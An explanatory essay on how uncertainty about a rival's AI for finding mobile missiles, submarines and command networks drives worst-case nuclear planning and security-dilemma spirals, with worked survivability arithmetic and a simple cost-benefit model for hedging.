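# The Security Dilemma and Worst-Case Planning over AI in Nuclear Forces

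## The security dilemma, worst-case planning and nuclear retaliation

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less secure, even though neither wants to attack. Nuclear-armed states have faced this dilemma since the early Cold War, because many of the weapons and sensors that help a state survive an attack would also help it carry one out. Artificial intelligence (AI) adds a new source of doubt. Software can now sort satellite images, combine readings from many sensors and help draft operational plans, but a government can seldom tell how well a rival's software does these tasks.

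Suppose that two nuclear-armed states, A and B, live in uneasy peace. A buys an AI system to analyse satellite images, mainly to watch the missiles of a small third country. B keeps part of its nuclear force on trucks in its forests, and its planners notice that software able to spot the third country's missiles might also spot the trucks. No one has established whether it can, but B would only waste some money by preparing for a threat that didn't exist, whereas it could quickly lose its weapons by ignoring a real one. So B builds more trucks, scatters them more widely and shortens the time it needs to fire. A's planners watch this and start to wonder what B is getting ready for.

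The worst-case argument about AI and nuclear weapons is that states may build weapons, disperse them or prepare to launch them faster because of what a rival's AI might do, regardless of what it can actually do. The opacity argument is a separate claim about state A's attempt to reassure state B. A could invite B to count missiles or measure a radar, but it would find it much harder to show B the limits of a machine-learning system, because A's own engineers can't fully determine those limits by inspecting the system's contents.

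The example resembles a real case. Geist and Lohn (2018) report that the United States wants to be able to track the mobile missiles of a minor nuclear power, and that leaders in Moscow and Beijing worry that more advanced tracking would put their own, better protected weapons at risk. Their paper, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, drew on expert workshops at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They argue that a rival's belief in a tracking system is enough to make it destabilising. This judgement about incentives needs testing against what states have done.

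### Fear without a wish to expand

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). In his account, groups live side by side with no authority above them. Each worries that the others may attack or dominate it, so it gathers power to escape theirs. The others then feel less secure and must "prepare for the worst", and since no group ever feels entirely safe, they all keep accumulating power. This can happen even if no group wants its neighbours' land. Herz thought the dilemma was as old as human society and saw the atomic stand-off of his own day as its extreme form.

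The British navy illustrated the security dilemma before the nuclear age. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies. Between the world wars, Ramsay MacDonald told the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. Jervis (1978) points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that the problem was the consequences of British policy and had little to do with British wishes. Jervis also asks when the dilemma is severe and when it is mild, which matters later for how a rival interprets a response.

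A rivalry in which one side does want to expand is different from a security dilemma. Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, call it a "strategic challenge". Once leaders conclude that another state is a definite threat, they no longer face a dilemma about how to interpret it, though their conclusion may be mistaken. In the mid-1930s the British government had not yet decided whether Germany was such a threat. Confronting German rearmament might have inflamed German nationalism, and accepting it might have given Germany a head start. In hindsight, Germany was bent on expansion and restraint was the wrong policy. Restraint can be the right policy towards a rival that is arming out of fear, but that rival may buy the same weapons as one that wants to expand.

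Today's nuclear powers can be both frightened and ambitious. Geist and Lohn observe that the United States, Russia and China all want to keep retaliation against attacks on their homelands credible, while each also seeks advantages in its own region.

### Why deterrence needs a force that survives

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading a rival from attacking by threatening to retaliate. Because the attacker may destroy some or all of a state's nuclear weapons first, deterrence depends on the weapons the state expects to survive an attack and be able to fire back. These are called its retaliatory force, or second-strike capability. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) responded to a journalist who had written that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a state with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers stood at ten separate sites,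 in shelters that could withstand almost anything short of the crater itself, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack.

Wohlstetter lists survival as one of several obstacles to retaliation. A retaliatory force must operate safely and affordably for years in peacetime and then survive an attack. Its commanders must decide to retaliate and communicate the order. The weapons must then reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy their targets despite shelters and evacuation. Most of the worry about AI concerns whether the weapons would survive and whether the order would reach them.

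Nine states have nuclear weapons. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that these states held about 9,745 warheads for potential use in January 2026, of which 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft. All nine put a high priority on a secure second strike. Bombers still carry some of the weapons. States protect their missiles mainly by putting them in silos, on mobile launchers or in submarines.

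A silo is a reinforced underground shaft. Its position is fixed, so it relies on hardness and numbers for protection. Lieber and Press, in International Security's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), show that better accuracy has badly weakened that protection. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had roughly a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo; by 2017 they put the chance at about 90 per cent. An attack on 200 silos with one warhead each would have left about 182 intact at the 1985 accuracy and would leave about 20 at the 2017 accuracy. A second warhead for each silo would cut the 20 to 2, if the two warheads failed independently. Without AI playing any part in the calculation, the share of weapons left after the attack, called the survival fraction, falls from 91 per cent to 10 per cent with better accuracy, and to 1 per cent with the second warhead.

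A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries and fires a missile and moves to avoid being found. An accurate weapon is of little use against it unless the attacker knows where it was recently. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Russia and China both rely on mobile launchers, while the United States, Britain and France use none for their nuclear missiles.

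Submarines hide in the ocean, and a single one can carry a large part of a country's deployed warheads. Britain keeps at least one on patrol at all times. But Lieber and Press note that during parts of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet ballistic-missile submarine on deployment. States had already moved weapons out of silos and into hiding because missiles had become accurate enough to threaten the silos. If AI makes hidden weapons easier to find, it threatens the forces that states adopted to solve that problem.

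A disarming strike is an attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before they can be used. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that, besides destroying the silos, the attacker would have to do three things almost at once. It would have to locate every submarine at sea and sink it within minutes, and find and destroy the mobile launchers, which scatter in a crisis. It would also have to prevent launch on warning, in which the victim fires after its sensors report an attack but before the attacking weapons land. If the three tasks were independent and the attacker had a 90 per cent chance at each, it would manage all three about 73 per cent of the time. In many of the remaining cases the victim could still fire back. A real improvement in one kind of search can therefore fall well short of a disarming capability, though the victim's planners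 may not feel able to rely on that.

### Warning, targeting and command

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a roundtable whose participants counted eight possible uses for AI in nuclear forces, including weapons research, maintenance and training. Software that predicts when a pump will fail is unlikely to alarm a rival, and most of the fear concerns three other uses.

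The first is warning of attack. AI can combine data from satellites and radars and may detect a launch sooner than human operators would. The danger is that people will believe a false alarm. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, describe "automation bias", in which users defer to the machine instead of using their own judgement, and warn that poorly designed automation can make a warning system harder for its users to understand. B therefore has reason to worry about A's warning software even if A is entirely peaceful, since B would suffer the consequences of A's mistake.

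The worst-case argument centres on using AI to find and target weapons. Machine learning could in principle sift large amounts of sensor data for launchers and submarines. Horowitz and colleagues think rivals are more likely to believe in such a capability than it is to work. They note that a disarming strike needs locations in real time, so a truck's position an hour ago may be useless. In the late 1980s an American research project, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, had already tried to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bomber crews to attack Soviet mobile missiles. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a country that fears losing hidden weapons in this way may feel pressure to use them early.

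AI can also support or disrupt nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, sensors, computers and communications that a state uses to detect attack, decide on nuclear use and pass on orders. A might use AI to route messages or advise its own leaders. It might also use AI to help break into B's networks or plant false information, so that B's missiles survive but the order to fire them never arrives or is based on a false account of events. Governments often respond to these concerns by promising to keep a human in charge of the decision. NTI (2025), a nuclear security organisation, reports its advisers' concern that this may be necessary but not sufficient, because AI and other technologies can make the information that person receives unreliable.

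B's planners worry that A's targeting software might be good enough to find B's hidden trucks, and that A's warning software might raise false alarms. A demonstration that A's AI is highly reliable would ease the worry about false alarms but could make the worry about the trucks worse. Outsiders can only guess what states have already installed, because the systems are secret. Kristensen and Korda write that AI clearly contributes to many command and communication systems, and that analysts assume its main role so far is in support functions such as maintenance and routine monitoring, rather than in targeting or launch decisions.

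### Written rules and trained systems

The Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment used expert systems, a kind of AI that follows rules written by people. For example, a rule for finding missile trucks might flag any vehicle that is longer than fifteen metres, has eight axles and is within two kilometres of a known base. Horowitz and colleagues note that rule-based systems fly airliners on autopilot and have been used in nuclear operations for decades. They work well in predictable settings but often perform poorly in new ones. Anyone who obtains the rules can at least work out some of what they will miss, such as a truck parked three kilometres from the nearest known base.

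Engineers train a machine-learning system on examples instead of writing such a rule. They collect thousands of satellite images, and people label the ones that contain a missile truck. The system is a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, which start out more or less random. It takes in an image as a grid of brightness values and produces a score for how likely the image is to contain a truck. A training program compares the score with the human label and calculates whether raising or lowering each adjustable number slightly would have reduced the error. It shifts each number a little in the direction that reduces the error, then moves on to more images, going through the collection many times. Finally, the engineers test the system on labelled images that they kept out of the training.

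They end up with a file of numbers, and no line in it corresponds to "eight axles". Researchers can analyse such files, but no method lets an inspector determine everything the system will find or miss. Test results are informative about images like those in the test, but less so about snow, a new camouflage net or a different make of truck. The same program can also find ships or trucks depending on the images it trained on, so B can infer little about its possible uses from its stated purpose. Opacity is this difficulty of telling what a machine-learning system can and will do from its contents or from limited tests. It also affects the owner. Horowitz and colleagues describe how an adversary can craft inputs that make such a system confidently wrong, or tamper with its training data, so A's system may be less capable than A believes.

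### What a rival can do and what it intends

B's planners can fear both A's capabilities and its intentions. The threat from A's capabilities depends on whether its software can find the trucks and whether its missiles are fast enough to hit them once found. B might be sure that A is hostile and still feel safe because A can't find the trucks. It might also trust A's present leaders but worry about who comes next because, as Jervis puts it, leaders who accept the status quo cannot bind their successors to it.

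Planners therefore tend to give capability more weight than intention, because intentions can change within a week, while a submarine fleet takes years to build and rivals can usually observe the work. AI makes capability a less reliable guide. Participants in Geist and Lohn's workshop assumed that AI could advance much faster than the military buys new weapons, so a software update that B never sees might make A's existing satellites considerably more useful.

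Worst-case planning means preparing for the most dangerous capability a rival could plausibly have, rather than the most likely one. Booth and Wheeler quote the political scientist Barry Posen as saying that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible". The choice of assumption can make a large difference. Suppose B wants 30 trucks to survive an attack, and A destroys every truck it finds. If B's analysts think A would most likely find 5 per cent of the trucks, B needs 32 to plan for that case. If they can't rule out that A would find 90 per cent, B needs 300 to plan for the worst case.

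A serious argument supports the cautious figure. Wohlstetter mocked "Western-preferred Soviet strategies", plans that Western analysts attributed to Moscow because they were convenient to defend against. He also recalled that the Nobel laureate Patrick Blackett, in a 1956 book, had called it unlikely that hydrogen bombs could be made small enough for an intercontinental missile, when secret work had already made that judgment out of date. The argument against the cautious figure is that the extra 268 trucks are themselves a capability, and A's planners have their own worst case to consider. If A responds in kind, the two sides enter a spiral in which each one's precautions cause the other to take more.

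One way to interrupt a spiral is for A to reassure B that it will not be attacked if it refrains from what A is trying to deter. This differs from deterrence, which depends on B believing that A would strike back. A could offer reassurance by promising to limit when it would use nuclear weapons, but that would address only its intentions. B's planners are working from the 90 per cent figure, and to lower it they need some evidence of how many trucks the software can find.

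## Estimating what a rival's AI could do to retaliatory forces

B's planners can begin with A's hardware, because much of it is hard to hide. They can count A's satellites and missiles, watch which submarines are in port, locate the bases that hold its shorter-range weapons, follow its exercises and read what its engineers publish. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, by Graham and Singer, describes a five-layer network of sensors that the Chinese military is building across the western Pacific, from the seabed to space. Chinese and Russian forces practised hunting submarines at an exercise near Vladivostok in August 2025, and shared what they were tracking in real time. A foreign analyst could learn from this that the two navies can exchange tracks, but not how often the tracks are right.

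Advances in software are harder for a rival to detect than new hardware. A data centre is large and uses a lot of electricity, but it looks the same from outside whether its owner is training a chatbot or a model that finds missile launchers. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that rivals would notice if the United States filled the oceans with sensors or built a huge missile defence, and would have more time to respond than if the country only got better at processing intelligence it already collects.

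Nuclear tests were easier to detect than advances in AI. In 1949 American and British weather aircraft caught radioactive particles from the first Soviet test on paper filters, and even then some senior officials in Washington didn't want to believe that the American monopoly had ended. An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, argues that governments are unlikely to have a comparable way to detect the first superintelligent AI. A modest improvement in a rival AI's ability to detect launchers would be even harder to notice.

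B most needs to know A's real error rate, or how often the software misses a truck or mistakes something else for one. B can guess at some of the training data. China parades its launchers through Beijing, and Winter-Levy notes that public images of them, and details such as their weight and speed, could help train a detector. But two nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war. Geist and Lohn observe that engineers therefore have no real examples and must rely on simulations, wargames and exercises.

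A may therefore be wrong about its own software. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes a pattern in which people overrate a new technology and later trust it too little. If A acts confidently, B learns what A believes but very little about how many trucks the software would find. B knows far more about A's hardware than about its software, so it helps to identify which steps of an attack depend on hardware and which on software.

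### From finding a launcher to firing at it

To destroy a mobile launcher, A has to find it, identify it, track it, pass its location to a weapon, strike it and confirm that it is gone. Finding it depends mainly on sensors, since software can't detect a launcher that no sensor has picked up. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* considers using radar and optical satellites, ground sensors, intercepted signals and drones to find launchers. AI helps when these sources produce more data than people can review, which Winter-Levy thinks is probably already the case for the United States.

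Machine learning can help most with identifying launchers, because a launcher can resemble an ordinary lorry from orbit and there are far more lorries. Suppose B has 100 launchers among 100,000 heavy vehicles. Software that flags 95 per cent of the launchers and 1 per cent of everything else would flag 95 launchers and about 1,000 other vehicles, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct. If better software cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent, it would flag about 10 other vehicles, and about nine flags in ten would be correct.

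B could undo much of that improvement with decoys. If it put out 200 that the software flagged as often as real launchers, A would have about 295 flags, only 95 of them for real launchers, and would have to strike them all or guess. Russian and Ukrainian troops already use large numbers of decoys that imitate the look, heat and radar reflection of real equipment, according to the Modern War Institute. At Geist and Lohn's workshops, a group made up mostly of nuclear-security experts concluded that AI could enable a state to track and target a rival's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on machine-generated fakes, thought the target state would always be able to trick the software.

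To track a launcher, A must keep locating it as it moves. A satellite in low orbit passes over quickly, and A then sees nothing until the next one arrives. AI can infer a likely route from scattered sightings, much as Cold War planners studied patterns in how the Soviet Union moved its missiles. This works as long as the crews keep to their habits. Drones could watch continuously, as Horowitz notes, but they would have to survive over B's territory.

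The next step, passing on the location, is a race against the launcher's speed. At 40 km/h, a launcher can be up to 6.7 km from its last known position after 10 minutes, which puts it anywhere in a circle of about 140 square km. After 30 minutes the radius is 20 km and the area about 1,260 square km. Tripling the delay makes the area nine times larger. (The circle is too generous to B, since launchers mostly keep to roads.)

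AI can almost eliminate the time it takes to find a launcher in a satellite image. Suppose an image is 10 minutes old when it reaches A's analysts, the order to fire takes 5 minutes and the missile flies for 10. If the analysts need two hours to find the launcher, it could be anywhere in an area of about 29,000 square km by the time the missile lands. If software finds it in seconds, the area falls to about 870 square km. Faster software would gain A almost nothing after that, because the remaining 25 minutes come from the satellite, the commanders and the missile.

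### How many warheads each launcher needs

A launcher can keep moving after A fires at it, so A may need several warheads to destroy it. Geist and Lohn's 2018 paper reports a RAND calculation of how many. The calculation assumes that A knows exactly where the launcher was at the last update, then compares the area the launcher could have reached with the area each weapon would destroy. With a ten-minute flight, A would need three 475-kiloton W88 warheads or five 100-kiloton W76 warheads to cover one launcher. American submarines carry both types, and the Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons. If A fired accurate nuclear cruise missiles from nearby, one or two would be enough. Cruise missiles are slower than ballistic missiles, so the advantage comes from the short distance and the accuracy. At flight times of a few minutes, even conventional weapons might work.

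Covering 100 launchers would therefore take 300 W88s or 500 W76s, not counting any warheads aimed at silos. Better image analysis wouldn't reduce those numbers, because A would need that many even after locating every launcher. A could reduce them by sending the missile a new position in flight, which would leave the launcher less time to move before impact, but RAND judged that this would save many warheads only if the weapons had extremely sophisticated guidance on their final approach.

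The physics behind these figures has not changed since 2018, but the steps before launch have. Geist and Lohn wrote in 2018 that target recognition and combining sensor data remained "forbiddingly difficult". In 2026 Winter-Levy said of searching intelligence data for launchers that "in many ways, this is a proven application of AI systems". The United States also plans a constellation of radar satellites and will launch the first in 2028, according to AI Frontiers. American forces now face a version of B's problem. The US Army and Marine Corps have set up new units with mobile missile launchers for the Pacific, and Wermeling (2026), in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, treats it as an open question whether those launchers could survive against the Chinese military.

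B's planners can use the RAND figures to set an upper limit on their losses without knowing anything about A's software. Suppose they have built 300 trucks, so that the 30 they want would survive even if A could find 90 per cent. They count 600 W88 warheads that A could deliver in ten minutes, and expect A to aim 200 of them at silos. At three warheads per truck, the other 400 could cover about 133 trucks. Even if A's software found every truck, about 167 would survive, far more than B wants. To destroy 90 per cent of the trucks, A would need 810 warheads in addition to those aimed at silos.

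The ceiling holds only while A's weapons stay where they are. If A moved nuclear cruise missiles close to B's border and needed only one per truck, 270 would be enough. B should watch A's missile bases at least as carefully as its AI laboratories.

### Knowing whether the strike worked

The 2026 war in Iran showed how hard it can be to confirm the results of an attack. The United States and Israel began air strikes on 28 February, and one of President Trump's stated aims was to destroy Iran's ballistic missile capabilities (Sullivan, 2026, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*). In June, Trump said he knew "almost to the number" how many missiles and drones remained (The Jerusalem Post, *Only 21% of Iran's missile capacity left, Donald Trump says*).

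By November the United States estimated that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, at least half of its pre-war stock (Ben Ari, 2026). The Hebrew headline of Ben Ari's Ynet article contrasts the intelligence assessment with official talk of "destruction". Officials quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* found it difficult to track the exact number of missiles, whether in storage or ready to launch.

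The two figures don't measure quite the same thing. "Capacity" may include launchers and factories, and an Israeli source told Ynet that Iran was rearming, so some of the missiles may be new. Iran's missiles were also conventional and numerous, whereas A would watch a small nuclear force much more closely. However, the attackers in Iran had months to look for what they had missed, while A would have only minutes in a disarming strike and would discover any serious mistake when B launched its surviving missiles.

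### From one launcher to a hundred

Suppose A has a 90 per cent chance of finding a particular launcher, 60 per cent of identifying it, 70 per cent of tracking it, 95 per cent of passing on the location in time and 80 per cent of hitting it. If the steps are independent, A has a 29 per cent chance of destroying the launcher, so about 71 of B's 100 launchers would survive. If AI made identification and tracking perfect, the chance would rise to 68 per cent and about 32 would survive. B's loss would be grave, but further progress in those two steps could not increase it.

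If A has a much better system that destroys each launcher with probability 0.95, an average of five launchers out of 100 survive. The average isn't enough to tell whether A could disarm B, because that also depends on whether A's failures are independent or tend to occur together.

If the launchers survive or are destroyed independently of one another, the chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. If all the attacks succeed or fail together, there is a 95 per cent chance that none survives and a 5 per cent chance that all 100 do. A mixed case is probably more realistic. Suppose that nine times in ten the system works as designed and destroys each launcher with probability 0.999, and that one time in ten B has found a way to fool it, so it destroys only about half. On average, about five launchers still survive, but the chance that none survives is about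 81 per cent.

| How failures occur | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none survives | Chance that ten or fewer survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 5 | 0.6% | 99% |
| Works nine times in ten, fooled otherwise | 5 | 81% | 90% |
| All together | 5 | 95% | 95% |

Some failures are independent, such as a warhead malfunctioning or a truck happening to be under a bridge when the satellite passes. Software introduces failures that affect many launchers at once. If A uses the same model to examine every image, a type of camouflage net that hides one truck from the model may hide all of them, and a broken data link could spoil the whole attack. B can't tell from outside whether A's failures would be independent or shared. A can't be sure either, because it can't rehearse an attack on all of B's launchers without appearing to start one.

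Both sides can have reason to fear the same estimate. If failures are fully shared, A's president would have to accept a 5 per cent chance that B's entire force fires back, while B's planners would see a 95 per cent chance of losing that force. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who joined Winter-Levy on the podcast, asked whether a president told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons would believe it and, if so, be certain enough to attack.

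The last column of the table matters because governments disagree about what would count as success. According to Winter-Levy, the dominant view among academics is that a strike destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal is pointless, since the remaining 10 per cent would still be devastating. American policy, however, has long favoured "damage limitation", which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A government that would tolerate up to ten surviving missiles would do best if failures were independent. So B's estimate has to include a guess about how much retaliation A's leaders think they could bear.

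### The dispute over mobile launchers

*The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), published by FPRI, an American foreign-policy institute, argues that missile-hunting technology is making the United States and others increasingly able to attack nuclear forces even when they move. Studies of the sensors themselves have given more reason for doubt. In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 MIT thesis, MacDonald simulated constellations of radar satellites, which can image the ground at night and through cloud, to test whether they could track mobile launchers. They could, but this required 50 or more satellites and a few hundred billion dollars, and several cheap countermeasures could defeat them.

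*Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li's study of China's DF-31 missile, reached a more mixed conclusion. The American arsenal is so large that the missile's survival isn't guaranteed, but fairly simple Chinese countermeasures might prevent a proposed American radar system from tracking it continuously. Li thought neither country could be completely confident of an advantage.

The new argument for worrying starts with cost. In AI Frontiers, Pimpale, a policy researcher, forecasts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware by a factor of ten. That would reduce MacDonald's figure from a few hundred billion dollars to a few tens of billions. The savings would come from automating intellectual work. As support, Pimpale cites the accounts of two American space-launch companies, where research and development take 28 to 48 per cent of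 spending, and sales and administration another 21 to 22 per cent.

Those accounts are better evidence for a smaller saving than for a tenfold one. If AI made research, sales and administration free, 31 to 51 per cent of the cost would remain, so the hardware would be two or three times cheaper. For a tenfold saving, AI would also have to eliminate roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the production costs, which include materials, welding and assembly. Pimpale replies that bought-in components are expensive for the same reasons as finished products. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. This is a reasonable argument for large savings, but costs would fall tenfold only if it applied to nearly everything the companies buy.

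Cheaper satellites also wouldn't deal with MacDonald's other finding. Netting over a road costs very little, and it would hinder a cheap satellite as much as an expensive one. Horowitz adds that A would have to track launchers across a large country simultaneously and send their positions to its weapons while B tried to hide them. He doesn't rule this out, but says that counting on it "places a lot of faith in uncertain technologies". On the present evidence, B should expect A to find more launchers than it could have ten years ago, but should doubt that A could follow all of them at once.

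### Submarines

Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks most of the signals used to detect targets on land. Radar barely penetrates it, so navies rely mainly on sound. Passive sonar listens for a submarine's machinery and propeller, while active sonar sends out a pulse and waits for the echo. Machine learning can help pick a faint, regular noise out of the background. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined this use of AI along with quantum sensors, space-based sensors and other advances in acoustics, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection. He calls the gain evolutionary and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

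Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains why the gain from better signal processing is limited. A sonar operator can always detect more submarines by accepting weaker signals, but this also produces more false alarms, and processing can't fully make up for quieter submarines and a noisier ocean. Nuclear submarines are already so hard to hear that they occasionally collide. Warming seas may make them even harder to detect. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) simulated how sound travels in the North Atlantic and the western Pacific, and found that detection ranges are shrinking in most areas.

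Some researchers are much less confident about the longer term. *Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 Australian National University report by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, looks as far ahead as the 2050s and warns in its subtitle that the task of countering detection "may be insuperable". The 2050s are beyond the 20 years that Stefanick mainly has in mind, so both forecasts could be right.

Pimpale and Sanchez disagree more directly. Pimpale expects radar satellites to detect the surface wakes of moving submarines, and satellites with lasers to see submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine the satellites found. Sanchez looked at space-based sensors and found no real improvement. Horowitz doubts the drones would work, because they would have to run quietly for long periods with little room for batteries, and communicating under water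 is very difficult. For now the sceptics have the better case, because their objections rest on known physical limits, while Pimpale's system depends on several things no one has built yet.

The danger also varies with geography. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Stefanick reports that Chinese and Russian submarines, which are easier to hear and leave from ports near American allies, stay closer to home, protected by their own ships and aircraft. New sensors may help China and Russia more than they hurt them, because a country can install and maintain a sensor network more easily off its own coast than off an enemy's.

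Submarines are more vulnerable than trucks in one respect, because fewer of them need to be destroyed. If B had four submarines at sea and A could sink each one with probability 0.95, independently, A would sink all four 81 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent for 100 trucks. Missing even one could ruin the attack, since a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, but a force this small still depends on keeping A's chance against each boat very low. Winter-Levy explains that the Soviet submarines the US Navy trailed during the Cold War were easier to follow because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, though the Americans never came close to a complete disarming strike.

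### Command networks

The American command network has more than 150 separate systems, according to Lalwani, and some countries' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. AI makes little difference to the safety of these bunkers, because A may already know where they are and still can't destroy them.

A cyberattack is a more likely way to disable a command network, and it is the hardest part to estimate. Pimpale cites Mythos, an Anthropic AI model that can find software vulnerabilities. He thinks an attacker probably couldn't break into a warning system outright, but sees a risk that AI could help confuse or delay one. Delay could help A if it kept B's trucks and submarines waiting for orders while A was attacking them.

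A would have to get into B's network and stay there unnoticed, perhaps for months. It couldn't test its malware on the real target, and any model of the network would be only as accurate as A's knowledge of it. B can investigate this threat unusually well because it can attack its own systems with the best AI it has, but it still couldn't be sure that A had no better tools. Some countries also plan for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister for commanders to open if they conclude that Britain has been destroyed.

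### A large lead in AI

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect retaliatory forces to stay secure if AI improves at a pace that other states can match. They point out that destroying all of a rival's forces at once is difficult, and that defenders can often respond with cheap countermeasures. They are much less sure about a very fast advance. If one state's AI improves faster than its rivals can adapt, they think the rivals' weapons could be vulnerable for a time, with no defence ready.

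Pimpale thinks a large lead in AI could give a state more than a brief advantage. The state could build satellites, underwater drones and missile defences at the same time, and every countermeasure would be relatively more expensive for its rival. Missile defence is important to this argument because it would let the attacker tolerate some surviving weapons. Pimpale imagines tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Winter-Levy estimates that an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and says it would certainly not stop an arsenal the size of Russia's. Even at a tenth of that cost, the system for North Korea would take $350 billion, and decoys are usually cheaper to add than interceptors.

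The two sides disagree more about how quickly states could carry out the mechanism than about the mechanism itself. Pimpale's projects need factories and launch sites, which B could watch being built for years. A could improve its image analysis without B knowing, but this would only extract more from the sensors A already has, and A's armed forces would still need time to test the improvement and change their plans. Horowitz points out that there is almost no evidence yet about how AI will affect nuclear forces, so neither forecast has really been tested.

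B has most to fear when visible and invisible changes combine. A might put 60 radar satellites into orbit to watch shipping or a small third country. MacDonald found that tracking would require 50 or more, but B might reasonably decide that A's software wasn't good enough to follow trucks with them. If the software later improved, B would see no satellite launches or construction sites from which it could tell that its judgement was out of date.

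## Deciding what to assume when the estimate is uncertain

B's planners can use the number of warheads A has to calculate the most trucks they could lose. They have only a vague idea of how many trucks A's software could find. Trucks ordered now will take years to arrive, so the planners can't wait for a better estimate and have to choose an assumption to base their spending on.

### The arithmetic of caution

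A hedge is a precaution against a threat that may not be real, and taking it involves some loss either way. Suppose B loses c by hedging, and would lose L if the threat were real and B had not hedged. If the probability of the threat is p, B's expected loss is p × L without the hedge and c with it, assuming the hedge works. Hedging therefore has the lower expected loss whenever p × L is greater than c, which is the same as p being greater than c/L.

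If the hedge costs a thousandth of the loss, c/L is 0.1 per cent, and B should buy it if the probability of the threat is greater than one in a thousand. The threshold could be even lower when the loss is national destruction. There is no agreed way to put a price on a country, but a few hundred trucks cost very little by comparison. B's analysts could therefore reasonably recommend the trucks even if they think A almost certainly can't disarm B.

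The probability p is smaller than the chance that A could carry out the strike, because A must also be willing to. Suppose B's analysts see a 20 per cent chance that A's software could find nearly all the trucks, and a 2 per cent chance that A would attack if it could. Then p is 0.4 per cent, which is still four times the threshold, so B buys the trucks.

### When the hedge is dangerous too

The calculation so far assumes that a hedge costs only money. But B could lose control of a launcher it has sent into the forest, or mistakenly fire a missile it was holding ready. B's preparations might also frighten A into attacking first. Let r be the amount by which the hedge raises the probability of the same disaster. B's expected loss from the hedge is now c + r × L, and the hedge is worth buying only if p is greater than c/L + r. If r is 1 per cent, the threshold rises from 0.1 per cent to 1.1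 per cent, and B's 0.4 per cent no longer justifies the hedge.

A larger L makes c/L smaller but leaves r unchanged, because the hedge can cause the same loss that B adopted it to prevent. To justify a dangerous hedge, B's planners therefore have to argue that A's attack is more likely than the disaster the hedge might cause, not just that losing the country would be terrible.

Many hedges also work only some of the time. If a hedge prevents the loss in a fraction e of the cases where the threat is real, the threshold becomes (c/L + r)/e. The table keeps c/L at 0.1 per cent.

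| Added chance of disaster from the hedge (r) | Threshold if the hedge always works | Threshold if it works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.2% |

Very weak evidence is enough to justify B putting netting over its roads, because netting is cheap and unlikely to start a war. B should want much better evidence before it cuts the time it needs to fire.

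The model is crude. It treats p as fixed, though A may respond to B's trucks with more warheads, which would raise p. It counts the two disasters as equally bad, although one missile fired by accident might do less damage than a full attack. It also compares only averages, and B's leaders might accept a worse average to avoid a small chance of ruin, which would be a reason to fear r as well as p. The probabilities also have to cover the same period. A threat of 0.4 per cent a year comes to about 4 per cent over ten years, but a hedge kept in place for ten years adds its own risk each year.

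A bigger difficulty is that nobody can measure p or r. If B's analysts think that each could lie anywhere between 0.1 and 5 per cent, they can't decide whether to hedge by assuming the worst, because the worst case for p favours hedging and the worst case for r counts against it. A planner whose job is to protect the trucks may well assume the highest plausible p and hardly think about r, the risk from B's own missiles.

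### The RAND workshops

B acts on its analysts' estimate of p, whether or not that estimate is correct. Geist and Lohn made this the central point of their 2018 paper, which they wrote after three RAND workshops in May and June 2017 on the period up to 2040.

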